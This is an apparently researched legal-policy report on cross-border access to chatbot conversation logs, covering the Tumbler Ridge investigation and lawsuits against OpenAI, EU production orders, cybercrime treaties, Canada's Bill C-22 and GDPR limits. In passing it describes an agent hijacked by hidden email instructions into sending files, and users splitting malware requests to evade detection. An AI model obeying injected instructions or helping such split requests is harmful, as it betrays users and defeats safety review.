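The commissioner is examining how ChatGPT used personal information in its replies, such as details a user had uploaded or typed, rather than looking for a crime. The investigation also covers whether that use was appropriate, given that replies might influence behaviour. An AI safety investigator might ask nearly the same questions. Privacy law gives the regulator the power to demand logs here, although in disputes over logs it is usually cited as a reason to withhold them.

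The legal basis is the province's Personal Information Protection Act. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, the provincial commissioner joined an earlier investigation of ChatGPT under section 36(1)(a) of that Act. The Act also lets the commissioner order the production of documents during an investigation.

Press coverage does not include OpenAI's grounds for the challenge, and the company did not immediately answer La Presse Canadienne's request for comment. OpenAI could argue that a provincial regulator has no jurisdiction over a company based in California, or that the order is too broad, extends beyond privacy matters, or conflicts with the SCA.

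The grounds for any OpenAI win would matter to other regulators. If OpenAI won because the order was too broad, the commissioner could issue a narrower one. A win on jurisdiction would be much more serious, because the commissioner could not compel records from a foreign company whose product people in the province use every day.

Even an unchallenged investigation can take years. The commissioners announced their earlier ChatGPT investigation in May 2023 and published their findings in May 2026. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Backgrounder*, the British Columbia office found the complaint behind it well-founded and unresolved, while the federal office considered it conditionally resolved.

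### The lawsuits in California

The families and the province could also sue OpenAI in California, where it has its headquarters. In a US civil case, each side can use discovery to obtain relevant documents and testimony from the other. The plaintiffs don't need a treaty or a Canadian order to do this, and a California judge can punish OpenAI if it disobeys a discovery order.

Bond (2026) reported in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* that people who were present at the shooting, including students, filed 30 complaints against OpenAI and Altman in federal court in San Francisco on 2 September 2026. The province announced its own suit on 21 September. By mid-November there were 41 lawsuits, including one from the local school district. The plaintiffs say OpenAI was negligent in not warning the police. OpenAI denies that it had a duty to warn and argues that the First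 Amendment protects conversations with chatbots as it protects books and video games.

This route has produced more than the others, at least in public. By early November, the shooter's chat logs were in the court's files, and the plaintiffs knew enough about their contents to propose specific redactions. OpenAI was trying to stop the release of thousands of messages. It is unclear from the news reports how the plaintiffs obtained the logs or whether they all had the same access. But within about six weeks of announcing its lawsuit, the province was in a case whose files contained the records OpenAI had refused to give it.

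Getting records through a lawsuit requires a plaintiff with a claim, lawyers and a good deal of money. A lawsuit also comes after the harm, so it can't help a detective prevent an attack.

### OpenAI's argument for moving the lawsuits

OpenAI wants the California court to dismiss the cases in favour of the courts of British Columbia, arguing that the shooting involves the province's policing, mental health treatment, firearms regulation and schools. In motions described by Weichel's *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (2026), the company adds that witnesses and records are in the province and that evidence would be easier to compel there. MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026) lists police officers, mental health providers and school officials among these witnesses, whom a California court can't subpoena.

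In October, while those motions were before the California court, OpenAI was asking a British Columbia court to review the commissioner's order compelling it to produce evidence there. The two positions are awkward together, but they don't strictly contradict each other, because a company can accept that a province's courts should hear a lawsuit and still say that one of the province's regulators has asked for too much. The motions concern evidence that Canadians hold, which might help OpenAI show that other people's failures caused the deaths, whereas the order concerns evidence that OpenAI holds.

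The plaintiffs responded on 5 November that nearly everyone involved in reviewing the account was based in California, and that British Columbia's wrongful death rules could limit some families to little more than funeral costs. Each side prefers the court that can more easily obtain the other side's evidence. California is clearly the better place to examine what the model wrote and what the reviewers decided, but OpenAI has a reasonable argument for British Columbia if the question is why nobody in Tumbler Ridge stopped the attack.

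OpenAI has also argued the opposite in Canada. In September 2025 it asked an Ontario court to send a copyright suit by Canadian news publishers to the United States (Osman, 2025, *OpenAI asks court to move Canadian news publishers’ lawsuit to the U.S*). Justice Kimmel of the Ontario Superior Court held that Ontario had jurisdiction and was the right place for the case (Mondaq, *Canadian media vs OpenAI*). Such arguments depend on the facts of each case, and this one concerned the scraping of articles to train models. Still, a judge might reasonably want more than a general assurance that evidence will be easier to get in the other country.

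When American judges dismiss a case in favour of a foreign court, they often require the defendant to accept that court's jurisdiction and produce its evidence there. If the Tumbler Ridge cases moved to Canada on such terms, the families might keep their access to OpenAI's records. They could also apply under section 1782 of title 28 of the US Code, which lets a federal court order someone in its district to provide evidence for a foreign proceeding. The court may refuse, though, and the families would then have to deal with lawyers and judges in both countries.

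### Judge Corley's ruling of 3 December

On 3 December 2026 District Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered the release of most of the chat logs. US court filings are normally public, and anyone who wants one sealed must give specific and compelling reasons. Corley found that OpenAI and Altman had not done so. She considered a "blanket" sealing request especially inappropriate because the press had already published much of the material, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). *Mother Jones* had run two articles on the conversations that autumn.

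OpenAI cited the RCMP's ongoing investigation. Publishing evidence can damage an investigation, for instance by influencing witnesses, but neither the RCMP nor the province, which wanted the logs released, had asked the court to seal anything.

The company also cited British Columbia's privacy law. Corley called this a "vague reference" and noted that no person or body in the province had asserted a privacy interest, although the motions had been pending for more than a month. The commissioner who enforces that law was seeking records about the same user, but for an investigation, not for publication. A more specific objection, such as one from a friend whose medical history appears in the chats, might have fared better.

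OpenAI's remaining argument was that the SCA prohibits disclosing users' electronic communications. Corley found that the company had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT.

The judge granted only narrow redactions, at the plaintiffs' request. Passages with operational detail about explosives and other weapons are withheld for now, and the parties have 14 days to meet about a narrow proposal for filing them under seal. She rejected the plaintiffs' further request to redact possible sexual content involving a minor, because ChatGPT's responses to a user who identified herself as a minor in distress are a central issue in the cases. She ordered the remaining material to be released on 8 December.

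This concerns what the public may read in a civil case. Corley did not order OpenAI to give anything to the RCMP or the commissioner, and she did not rule on whether the commissioner's order is valid. The RCMP and the commissioner can read the published logs, which may satisfy part of the commissioner's demand. They would still lack OpenAI's internal policies, any reviewers' notes that remain private, and the technical records that might show which model version produced a reply.

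On the SCA, she found only that OpenAI had failed to prove its point, not that the Act can never cover a chatbot. Another judge doesn't have to follow her, and OpenAI could return with a fuller argument. The ruling also didn't depend on where the logs were stored. OpenAI's reported arguments for secrecy involved neither data localization nor a ban on sending personal data abroad.

### If the SCA does not cover chatbots

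If higher courts went further than Corley and held that the SCA does not apply to chatbots at all, OpenAI could send a user's conversations directly to the RCMP or a foreign regulator without violating the Act. A company could still refuse to share them, but it could no longer cite the SCA as a reason.

O'Leary's promise of direct contacts would be more useful if the Act does not cover ChatGPT, because OpenAI could then tell the RCMP everything at once. If the Act does apply, OpenAI can tell the RCMP who owns an account, but it may have to send the content of the chats through the FBI. Even a reviewer's summary of a threatening chat might count as content, because the Act's definition includes information about a message's meaning. Had OpenAI's argument in court succeeded, its promise to Canada would have been harder to keep.

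Mutual legal assistance might also become easier. The SCA is one reason American officials usually need a warrant to obtain message content for another country. Without it, they might be able to use a subpoena, which requires less evidence, although the US Constitution's protection against unreasonable searches could still require a warrant for something as private as a long series of chats.

If the SCA did not cover ChatGPT, foreign police would also lose a way to have records preserved. The Act lets US agencies require providers to preserve records, but only for the services it covers. A Canadian detective who asked a US agency for help might then have to rely on OpenAI to preserve the records voluntarily or wait for a subpoena.

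For the same reason, the CLOUD Act would cover less. Its rule that American orders cover data stored abroad applies to SCA providers, so prosecutors who wanted a chatbot log from a server in Ireland would have to rely on older case law about documents that a company controls overseas. An agreement between Canada and the United States would matter less for chatbots, because it would mainly lift a ban that no longer applied to them. It could still give companies a familiar procedure and users some safeguards.

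Those safeguards would be badly needed, because a chatbot company outside the SCA could no longer cite the Act's ban on disclosure when an authoritarian government demanded a user's messages. It would have to rely on other privacy laws, its own promises to users and its willingness to refuse. Congress could avoid this by extending the Act to chatbots and adding an emergency exception for foreign police, perhaps limited to countries whose courts and privacy laws meet a set standard. Under such a law, OpenAI could have sent a warning about the June 2025 account directly to the RCMP, while a demand from a country that didn't meet the standard would still have had to go through an American court.

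## European production orders and the cybercrime treaties

Since 18 August 2026, the EU's e-Evidence Regulation has let a French judge in a criminal case send a European Production Order for stored data directly to a company's representative in another EU country. This gives the Lyon investigator a route that doesn't start with the US government. Several cybercrime treaties offer other routes, most of them slower or narrower. Canada is close to passing a law that would let it join one of these treaties.

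### How a European Production Order works

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1543* covers companies that offer services in the EU, wherever they keep the data. A company with no establishment in the EU must appoint a legal representative in a member state. Bird & Bird's *EU e-Evidence Package* gives 18 August 2026 as the deadline for companies to tell the authorities whom they have designated to receive orders.

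OpenAI serves European consumers through an Irish subsidiary, so a French order for a ChatGPT conversation would probably go to Dublin. Ireland expects a large number of these orders and is creating an office to handle them, according to the *SIRIUS Electronic Evidence Situation Report 2025* (2026), an annual study by Europol and Eurojust, the EU's agencies for police and judicial cooperation.

A prosecutor can order the production of subscriber data, but only a judge or court can order the production of conversation content. Police may draft either kind of order if the right authority approves it. An order for content also requires that the suspected crime carry a maximum sentence of at least three years or appear on a short list that includes attacks on computer systems.

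That threshold could block access to the conversation in the Lyon case. If hidden instructions in an email hijacked the agent, the crime is probably an attack on a computer system, and the judge can order the conversation to be produced. If an employee told the agent to send the files, the only offence might be a breach of professional secrecy, which in France carries at most a year in prison, too little for the judge to issue an order. The investigator may need the log to find out which happened, although a reasonable suspicion of the more serious crime would presumably be enough.

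The company has ten days to answer, or eight hours if there is an imminent threat to someone's life or safety or to critical infrastructure. When a judge orders the company to produce content and either the crime or the user has no clear tie to France, the judge must also notify an authority in the representative's country, which can object on limited grounds. A company that ignores an order risks a fine of up to 2% of its worldwide annual turnover.

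The ten-day deadline for complying with a European Production Order is well within the roughly 30 days that OpenAI may hold a deleted chat. An investigator who needs longer can seek a European Preservation Order, which lasts 60 days and can be extended by 30, according to Prighter's *EU e-Evidence*. Neither order requires a company to have kept the log before the order arrived.

### When an order conflicts with foreign law

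The Stored Communications Act (SCA) might prohibit OpenAI from sending the conversation a French judge has ordered it to produce. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Digital Evidence in Europe* warns of this conflict and urges European and American officials to restart talks on a CLOUD Act agreement.

In such cases, the Regulation gives the company ten days from receiving the order to send a reasoned objection that sets out the foreign law and explains why it applies. The company may not object solely because the data is in another country, so a localization law that only fixes the place of storage would not be enough. If the French authority stands by its order, a French court reviews it. If the court finds a real conflict, it weighs the interests behind the foreign law, each country's connection to the case and the penalties the company might face. It can then uphold or lift the order.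 The company does not have to hand anything over until the procedure ends.

A company can use this procedure even if its home country has no agreement with the EU, which makes it more widely available than the CLOUD Act's equivalent. But OpenAI might struggle to win, because it would have to persuade a French court that the SCA covers ChatGPT, and Judge Corley found on 3 December that it had not shown this in California. If the French court found no conflict and an American court later disagreed, the company would have broken US law by obeying the order.

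The problem remains in an emergency, because the SCA's emergency exception covers only American agencies. EU transfer rules should seldom be an obstacle, since the data is entering the EU rather than leaving it.

### Does the Regulation cover chatbots and agents?

Like the SCA's definitions, the EU's don't mention chatbots. The Regulation covers telephone, email and domain name companies. In the wording published by the Government of Ireland, it also covers online services that "enable their users to communicate with each other" or that let users store or process data, provided that storage is "a defining component of the service".

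ChatGPT arguably passes the communication test because it added group chats in late 2025, and Reed Smith's *Understanding the scope of the e-Evidence Regulation and Directive* notes that a secondary messaging feature is enough. It would be odd, though, if a judge could obtain a user's private chats only because the product also offered group chats. A company might argue that the order should cover only the group chats.

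The storage test fits private chats better. ChatGPT keeps conversations and uploaded files so that users can return to them, and many people use it as a sort of notebook. OpenAI could reply that people use ChatGPT for its answers and that the archive is a convenience. Bird & Bird say the Regulation excludes software services in which storage is not essential. A court would probably side with an investigator seeking data from a consumer account with years of saved chats, but the investigator's case would be much weaker for an API under zero data retention, where the absence of storage is the selling point.

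Pinsent Masons reports that the European Commission has designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. That designation doesn't settle whether European production orders apply to ChatGPT, because the law governing those orders uses a different test.

Agent services vary more. One that remembers past tasks and keeps a customer's files between sessions looks like a storage service, but one that reads a mailbox, sends a reply and deletes its working files does not. Sending email doesn't clearly make the second a communication service either, since the email provider already fills that role.

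Business accounts are also difficult because an investigator must normally address the order to what data protection law calls the controller, the company that decides why and how personal data is used. For a business customer's logs, the controller is usually the customer. The Lyon investigator would therefore have to start with the accounting firm, and could go directly to the AI company only if the controller could not be identified or if approaching the firm might harm the investigation. The second exception would help if the firm's own managers were suspects.

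If the Regulation applies, its definition of content data seems wide enough to cover the model's written reasoning and tool calls, since it includes any digital text, image or sound that is not subscriber or traffic data. A reviewer's note about a user may also qualify. A test transcript probably does not, because it comes from an evaluation rather than from a service to a user.

### What European police were already getting

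Until the Regulation applied, European police mostly relied on foreign companies to hand over data voluntarily. Europol and Eurojust counted 303,289 requests to eight companies in 2024, about three and a half times as many as in 2018. The companies granted 76% of them, the highest share since the series began. Emergency requests rose by 32% in a year, to 28,608.

These figures are weak evidence about AI companies, because Google and Meta received 82% of the requests and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was in the sample. The success rate may not apply to chatbot conversations either, because officers most valued connection logs, phone numbers and IP addresses, which American companies may disclose voluntarily.

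Demand appears to be growing, however. In a survey of 197 EU officers, 8% named AI platforms among the services most relevant to their department's investigations in 2024, compared with none for 2023. That is only about 16 people, and each could pick up to five services, but the share has probably risen since.

All of these figures predate the new orders, which makes it harder to judge how well the orders work. In the autumn of 2025, most of a year before the launch, 40% of the officers surveyed said they were not at all familiar with the new rules, and one company warned of "huge implementation risks" because nobody knew how many orders would arrive. Some training came after the launch. From 30 September to 2 October 2026, 150 Italian prosecutors and judges attended a course in Milan on the Regulation and the Second Additional Protocol to the Budapest Convention.

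Judicial authorities also told Europol and Eurojust that they still lose evidence because companies keep data only briefly or not at all. The Regulation does not change this.

### The Budapest Convention

The Budapest Convention of 2001 is the main treaty on cybercrime. The Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026) lists 82 parties as of June 2026, including France, Canada and the United States. Parties can also use the treaty's evidence rules for any other crime that leaves electronic traces, such as a murder in which a chatbot log is evidence.

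Treaty members must be able to order companies to preserve and produce data, and must run a contact point that answers other members around the clock. If France asks the United States to preserve data, the United States must ensure it is kept for at least 60 days so that France can send a full request. The content itself still comes through mutual legal assistance, which involves delays.

The Convention also allows police to collect data stored in another member country if someone with lawful authority over it agrees. The Lyon firm could log in to its account and show the investigator the contents, without either of them asking the US government. This may be the fastest legal route when the account holder is the victim. But the firm can only show what its account displays, which may not include the model's reasoning or the provider's safety records.

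### The Second Additional Protocol

The Council of Europe opened a protocol to the Convention for signature in May 2022. It would mainly help investigators identify people. Article 7 lets authorities in one participating country order a company in another to disclose subscriber data. If the company refuses or doesn't answer within 30 days, they can ask its home country to enforce the order. Under Article 8, that country should try to serve the company within 45 days, then require it to hand over subscriber data within another 20 days and traffic data within another 45.

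The treaty covers conversations only in emergencies. When there is a significant and imminent risk to someone's life or safety, Article 9 lets police use the contact points to seek any stored data, including content, without first making a formal request for legal assistance. This could clearly help if a chatbot user in one country were planning an attack in another, provided the police already knew about the threat.

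Article 14 of the Protocol also limits how authorities may use the personal data they receive and how long they may keep it, and gives people a right to a remedy. In return, each member must accept that transfers on these terms satisfy its own data protection law and need no further authorisation. Members can instead rely on another agreement between them. A country can suspend transfers to a member that seriously or systematically breaks the terms. If the Protocol were in force among the countries concerned, data protection law would be a fairly weak reason for refusing a request under it.

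The Protocol is not yet in force because it needs five ratifications. In November 2026, the Council of Europe's *Second Additional Protocol to the Cybercrime Convention* listed four ratifications among 52 signatories, the latest by Costa Rica in April. The Protocol would take effect at least three months after a fifth ratification, and it would do little for requests to American AI companies until the United States ratified it.

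### Canada's Bill C-22

Canada signed the Protocol in June 2023. According to Geist, Justice Canada officials said at a briefing on an earlier bill that the cross-border provisions, now in Bill C-22, were intended to let Canada ratify the Protocol.

Under Canada's *Bill C-22* (2026), as the House of Commons passed it on 18 June, an officer who wants data from a foreign company first goes to a judge. The judge must find reasonable grounds to suspect that someone has committed or will commit an offence, and that the company has data that would help the investigation. The officer then has 30 days to send the request, which the company can decline.

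The request can cover transmission data and subscriber information, including pseudonyms and details of the user's devices, but not what anyone wrote. CP24's *MPs to hear from privacy czar, tech giants, police* (2026) names OpenAI among the companies that might receive these requests. The power would have helped little in the Tumbler Ridge investigation, where police knew the suspect's name but lacked the conversations. It would help much more when a detective has a screenshot of a threatening chat but no name.

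Officials have described a hypothetical sextortion case in which police would ask Meta for a suspect's IP address, have a Canadian internet provider confirm that it serves that address, and then obtain an order for the customer's name. The Deep Dive's *Why Bill C-22 Still Gives Police Warrantless Reach* also reports a real case from Ottawa, where investigators waited 12 days to 11 weeks for data on six social media accounts that had allegedly spread sexualised deepfakes.

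#### Geist's objection and the government's case

Geist objects that the American court's review would be lost and that the one remaining judge, in Canada, would apply the lower standard of suspicion rather than belief. Geist points out that Canada could ratify the Protocol and opt out of Article 7, a choice the federal privacy commissioner called "the clearest, simplest, and least contentious option from a privacy perspective".

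In *Bill C-22* (2026), the Department of Justice Canada argues in the government's defence that subscriber and transmission data are not particularly sensitive by themselves, that courts already accept reasonable suspicion as a standard for some searches, and that the judge can refuse or narrow a request.

Both sides have a point, because they are comparing the bill with different things. C-22 offers less protection than mutual legal assistance, but it involves a judge, whereas American companies may already give subscriber data to Canadian police without any court's involvement. The government's claim about sensitivity is weaker for a chatbot than for a telephone, because if a pseudonymous user's medical or sexual confessions are already known, the name on the account may be enough to identify the person who made them.

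Member countries can also keep some of the review that Geist fears losing. Hungary and Costa Rica require notice of every Article 7 order sent to a company on their territory, along with a summary of the facts, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Second Additional Protocol to the Convention on Cybercrime*. They also require a prosecutor, judge or other independent authority to issue or supervise the order. Canada could require the same, though this would protect data held in Canada rather than Canadians' data in California.

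C-22 would let the justice minister authorise officials to seek enforcement of a foreign decision against a company in Canada, but a Canadian judge would still have to approve it. In *(Un)forced Errors*, Khoo, Israel and Robertson (2026) argued that the bill appears to prepare for both the Protocol and a CLOUD Act agreement. They asked the House committee to suspend its study of this part of the bill until the government had followed its own policy on presenting treaties to Parliament. They also want protections such as dual criminality, which would limit cooperation to conduct that is a crime in both countries.

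#### Tips, metadata and the bill's status

The bill also confirms that police may receive and act on information that someone lawfully holds and volunteers. As far as Canadian law is concerned, that would include a warning from OpenAI about a dangerous user. The government says the provision only clarifies existing law, while Khoo and colleagues argue that it would let a company give up its users' constitutional rights.

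Under another part of C-22, the government could order almost any electronic service to keep metadata for up to a year, according to Khoo and colleagues. If a chatbot provider received such an order, police could learn when an account was active long after its conversations had been deleted. The drawback is that the provider would hold sensitive records about all its users, nearly all of whom are innocent. *Doubling Down on Metadata* (Geist, 2026) reports that a Senate committee rejected a proposal to limit the orders to metadata that companies already collect, but added a requirement that obligations be necessary and proportionate, over the objections of the bill's sponsor.

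According to *I Obviously Believe It Can* (Geist, 2026), the Senate passed C-22 by 58 votes to 6 on 3 December 2026. The senators amended the bill, so it has gone back to the House of Commons and is not yet law. The government opposes the requirement of necessity and proportionality and may try to remove it.

### The UN Convention against Cybercrime

The United Nations adopted a separate cybercrime treaty in December 2024. Its members would help each other collect electronic evidence, including content, for any crime with a maximum sentence of at least four years. Requests would go from state to state, much as in mutual legal assistance, and the treaty gives foreign police no right to send orders directly to a company.

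The treaty needs 40 members to enter into force, according to UNODC, the UN's office on drugs and crime, and is open for signature until 31 December 2026. The Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* lists 20 new signatures between late April and late September 2026, including those of Germany, Canada, the Netherlands and India. But only Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam were known to have ratified it by then. The United States didn't sign at the opening ceremony in Hanoi, so the treaty doesn't give investigators access to most American chatbot logs.

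Human Rights Watch, Privacy International and other groups object that the four-year threshold depends on the punishment, whatever the conduct. Some governments impose long sentences for criticising officials or for same-sex relationships, and could ask for evidence of those "serious crimes". The treaty also leaves most safeguards to each country's law.

The treaty allows a country to refuse a request if it has good reason to think the aim is to punish someone for political opinions, religion or ethnicity, or if the conduct is not a crime under its own law. These grounds protect people only when the country receiving the request wants to use them. They do not help a dissident whose chats can be obtained by a government willing to cooperate, and those chats may contain thoughts the person never shared with anyone else.

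### What each instrument allows

| Instrument | Data covered | Who may ask | Must the company comply? | Time limit | Can a regulator or safety institute use it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU production order (since August 2026) | Subscriber, traffic and content data | A judge or court; also a prosecutor for subscriber data | Yes, subject to a conflict-of-law review | 10 days, or 8 hours in an emergency | A regulator only if it investigates crimes and gets the necessary approval; an institute cannot |
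| Budapest Convention (in force) | Any stored data | A member state, through mutual legal assistance | Yes, once its home country orders it to | None for production; preservation lasts at least 60 days | Only through a criminal investigation |
| Second Protocol, Article 7 (not in force) | Subscriber data | A member state's investigating authorities | Not at first; its home country can enforce the order | 30 days before enforcement | Only through a criminal investigation |
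| Second Protocol, Article 9 (not in force) | Any stored data, in an emergency | A member state, through the contact points | Depends on its home country's law | No fixed limit | Only through a criminal investigation |
| Canada's Bill C-22 (not yet law) | Subscriber and transmission data | Police or another public officer, with a judge's permission | No | None for the company | A regulator that enforces federal offences might; an institute cannot |
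| UN convention (not in force) | Any stored data, for serious crimes | A member state, through mutual legal assistance | Yes, once its home country orders it to | No fixed limit | Only through a criminal investigation |

An AI safety institute can't easily avoid these limits by asking the police for a copy. Article 14 of the Protocol, for example, bars authorities from reusing personal data for a purpose incompatible with the criminal case. An institute studying why an agent failed might have to show that its work was part of the criminal investigation, or ask for a copy with the personal data removed.

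## European users' conversations and a US court's preservation order

The orders and treaties described so far mostly help European police bring data into the EU, so the EU's own transfer rules seldom restrict them. Those rules matter more when a foreign court or agency wants Europeans' data. This happened with chatbot logs on a very large scale in *The New York Times*' copyright case against OpenAI. A court in Manhattan first made the company keep conversations that users around the world had deleted, and later made it hand over 20 million conversations that users had not deleted.

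### The order to keep deleted chats

The *Times* and several other news publishers accuse OpenAI of training its models on their articles without permission. They also say people use ChatGPT to read the articles without paying, and they need ChatGPT's responses to users to prove it. OpenAI had tens of billions of stored conversations, and both sides accepted that they could only study a sample. But the publishers suspected that people who had used ChatGPT to get around a paywall would delete their conversations, so they asked the court to stop the deletions.

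Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused the publishers' request in January 2025. On 12 May they tried again, accusing OpenAI of destroying data in response to the litigation. The next day, before OpenAI had replied, Wang ordered it to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted". In practice, this covered the consumer and Team versions of ChatGPT and most use of OpenAI's API. ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu were exempt, as were API customers with zero data retention.

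In a formal objection on 3 June, OpenAI (2025) argued that the publishers had no evidence that anyone had deleted chats to hide what they had done, and that the publishers had implicitly conceded that at least 99.994% of the data was irrelevant to their claims. It denied destroying any data because of the case. The company wrote at length about the privacy of its users "around the world", but cited only American cases and rules.

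OpenAI also published questions and answers for users in *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025). One question was whether the order violated the GDPR. OpenAI replied that it had to follow the law and that the demand did not fit its privacy standards, which does not directly answer the question.

OpenAI would have had difficulty justifying the retention of European users' conversations under the GDPR. The regulation lets people have their data erased, with exceptions that include legal obligations and legal claims. The obligation has to come from EU or member state law, so the New York court's order doesn't qualify. The exception for legal claims covers only data necessary for the claim, and OpenAI weakened its case for using that exception by telling the US court that nearly all of this data was irrelevant.

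### The exclusion of European conversations

The parties agreed to end OpenAI's duty to keep newly deleted chats. The duty ended as of 26 September under the US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), dated 9 October. OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already preserved, except for logs of requests from the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), Switzerland or the United Kingdom.

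The stipulation gives no reason for this exclusion. The most likely reason is European data law, because the excluded countries are those where the GDPR or a similar law applies. The exclusion depended on where the request came from rather than where the user lived, so a Parisian on holiday in New York would not have benefited.

The exclusion had an exception. The publishers had named nearly 90 website domains, a few of them Spanish or British, and OpenAI agreed to keep the logs of accounts associated with those domains wherever the requests came from. A European user's chats could therefore still be preserved if the publishers had a specific reason to want them.

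For about four and a half months, OpenAI kept chats that European users had told it to delete, and European law did not prevent it. No court ruled on whether this was lawful under the GDPR. The October agreement left OpenAI free to delete the European chats, and the GDPR probably obliged it to, since it no longer had to keep them for the litigation. An investigator in Lyon who needed a chat that a suspect had deleted in June 2025 might have found it still on OpenAI's systems that September, but probably not a few months later. Privacy law, if it was behind the exclusion, would have hindered that investigator by causing the log to be deleted, rather than by restricting its transfer abroad.

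### The order to produce 20 million conversations

The publishers also sought conversations that OpenAI had kept in the ordinary way. In November 2025, Wang's *Order* directed OpenAI to produce 20 million "retained, anonymized" consumer logs. Anderson Kill, a law firm, dates the sample to between December 2022 and November 2024 and notes that it left out temporary and deleted chats. So these were not the chats that OpenAI had set aside under the preservation order.

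OpenAI objected that more than 99.99% of the conversations were irrelevant to the publishers' claims. Wang declined to reconsider and then ordered the company to give the same logs to a second group of plaintiffs in a class action, according to OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law* (2025) of 10 December.

District Judge Sidney Stein upheld both orders on 5 January 2026, about six months after the publishers' motion of July 2025. Stein found that Wang had "adequately balanced" users' privacy against the relevance of the logs, as quoted in MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026). The safeguards that mattered, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026), were that the sample was a small fraction of the whole, OpenAI would remove identifying details, and a protective order restricted what the plaintiffs could do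 with the logs.

In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, bringing the total to 108 million conversations. *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) reported that the additional logs dated from before OpenAI introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected books and articles. The parties were to discuss privacy protections for these logs at a confidential conference, according to *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026). *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (Christakis, 2026) points out that nearly all of the 108 million conversations belong to people not involved in the lawsuit, and no legal privilege protects them as it would a conversation with a lawyer.

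It is unclear how many of the 108 million came from Europe. The October exclusion doesn't answer this, because it applied only to the data OpenAI had separated under the preservation order. If OpenAI removed enough detail that nobody could reasonably identify the users, the GDPR would not apply to the logs. But people type their names, employers and illnesses into chatbots, so a conversation can identify its author even without an account name.

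### Article 48 and the two-step test

European companies usually cite Article 48 of the GDPR against foreign demands for personal data. Under it, a foreign court's judgment or authority's decision that requires a company to hand over personal data is enforceable in the EU only if it rests on an international agreement, such as a mutual legal assistance treaty. The article applies "without prejudice" to the GDPR's other grounds for sending data abroad.

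That phrase is the reason Article 48 is not a complete ban. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, explained it in its *Guidelines 02/2024 on Article 48 GDPR* (2025). A foreign order has no force of its own in the EU, but the company may still be free to comply if the disclosure meets the GDPR's other requirements. It needs a legal basis under Article 6 for disclosing the data to anyone and a ground under Chapter V for sending the data outside the EU, and the foreign request itself provides neither.

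The Board reads Article 48 as covering any official request from a foreign public authority, including financial regulators and medicines agencies as well as police. This applies whatever the authority calls the request, and whether or not the company risks a penalty for refusing. Article 48 does not cover a request to a parent company in the authority's own country, even if the parent then asks its European subsidiary for the data, but the subsidiary still has to pass both tests.

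That is close to what happened in New York, where an American court gave orders to an American company. American orders under the CLOUD Act often work the same way. The article that seems written for such conflicts may therefore have had little bearing on the largest conflict over chatbot logs so far.

### A request for 500 users' conversations

An invented case shows how the tests work. An Irish chatbot company finds 500 accounts in Germany whose users seem to be dividing up the work of writing malware so that no single request looks alarming. An AI safety institute in the United States hears about this and asks the company for every conversation from all 500 users, with account names, to find out whether American models would miss the same pattern. Some of the users are probably students or security researchers who asked similar questions for good reasons.

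Article 48 applies because this is an official request from a foreign authority. No treaty makes the request enforceable, so the company can ignore it. If the request had come from the FBI, the company should generally have referred the FBI to the Irish authorities under the mutual legal assistance treaty, according to the EDPB, but the institute cannot use that treaty.

The company may still want to help. It first needs one of the six legal bases in Article 6.

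| Legal basis | Does it support the request? | What would change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | Hardly. Asking would warn the suspects, and the Board considers consent usually unsuitable when official powers are involved | A user who wants to help, such as one whose account someone hijacked |
| Contract with the user | No. The Board rules it out for foreign authorities' requests | Nothing |
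| Legal obligation | No. The institute's letter creates none | An international agreement that obliges companies to answer such requests |
| Vital interests | No. The suspicion concerns a campaign, not a danger to someone's life | Evidence that a particular person is in danger, if no other basis fits |
| Public task | No. It needs a basis in EU or national law | An agreement that permits companies to cooperate, with a law to back it |
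| Legitimate interests | Not for everything the institute wants | A much narrower selection of conversations |

The company's best option is to rely on legitimate interests. It has its own interest in stopping people from using its chatbot to write malware, and the institute might help it do that. It must show that the disclosure is necessary for this purpose and that the users' rights don't outweigh its interest. The Board accepts this basis only in exceptional circumstances, and has previously said that a company's wish to avoid foreign penalties did not outweigh the rights of people whose data foreign police wanted.

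The request as written would fail because the institute doesn't need names, or one user's conversation about a divorce, to study how the users split up their requests. The company would have a decent argument if it sent only the flagged exchanges, without names, from the accounts where its reviewers had found strong evidence. The GDPR gives extra protection to data about health, religion and political opinions, so the company would also have to remove such data or find a separate exception for it. Additional restrictions apply to information about suspected crimes.

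The answer would also change if the accounts belonged to business customers. As with European Production Orders, the customers would normally be the controllers of their logs, so the Irish company would have to tell them about the request without undue delay and follow their instructions, unless EU or national law forbade telling them.

### Adequacy and the Data Privacy Framework

Even if the company has narrowed the request and has a legal basis, it still needs a ground for sending the conversations to the United States.

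The simplest route is an adequacy decision, in which the European Commission finds that another country protects personal data well enough for data to move there without further safeguards. The decision for the United States dates from July 2023 and covers only organisations that join the EU-US Data Privacy Framework. Bloomberg Law's *How EU–US Data Privacy Plan Might Fare in CJEU Appeal* (2025) describes the framework as a self-certification system for US companies. A government institute can't join it, so the request can't rely on the adequacy decision.

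The Irish company could send the logs to an American parent that has joined, and the Board says an adequacy decision may be a suitable tool for such transfers. But the parent would have promised to protect Europeans' data when passing it on, and a voluntary letter from an institute wouldn't release it from that promise.

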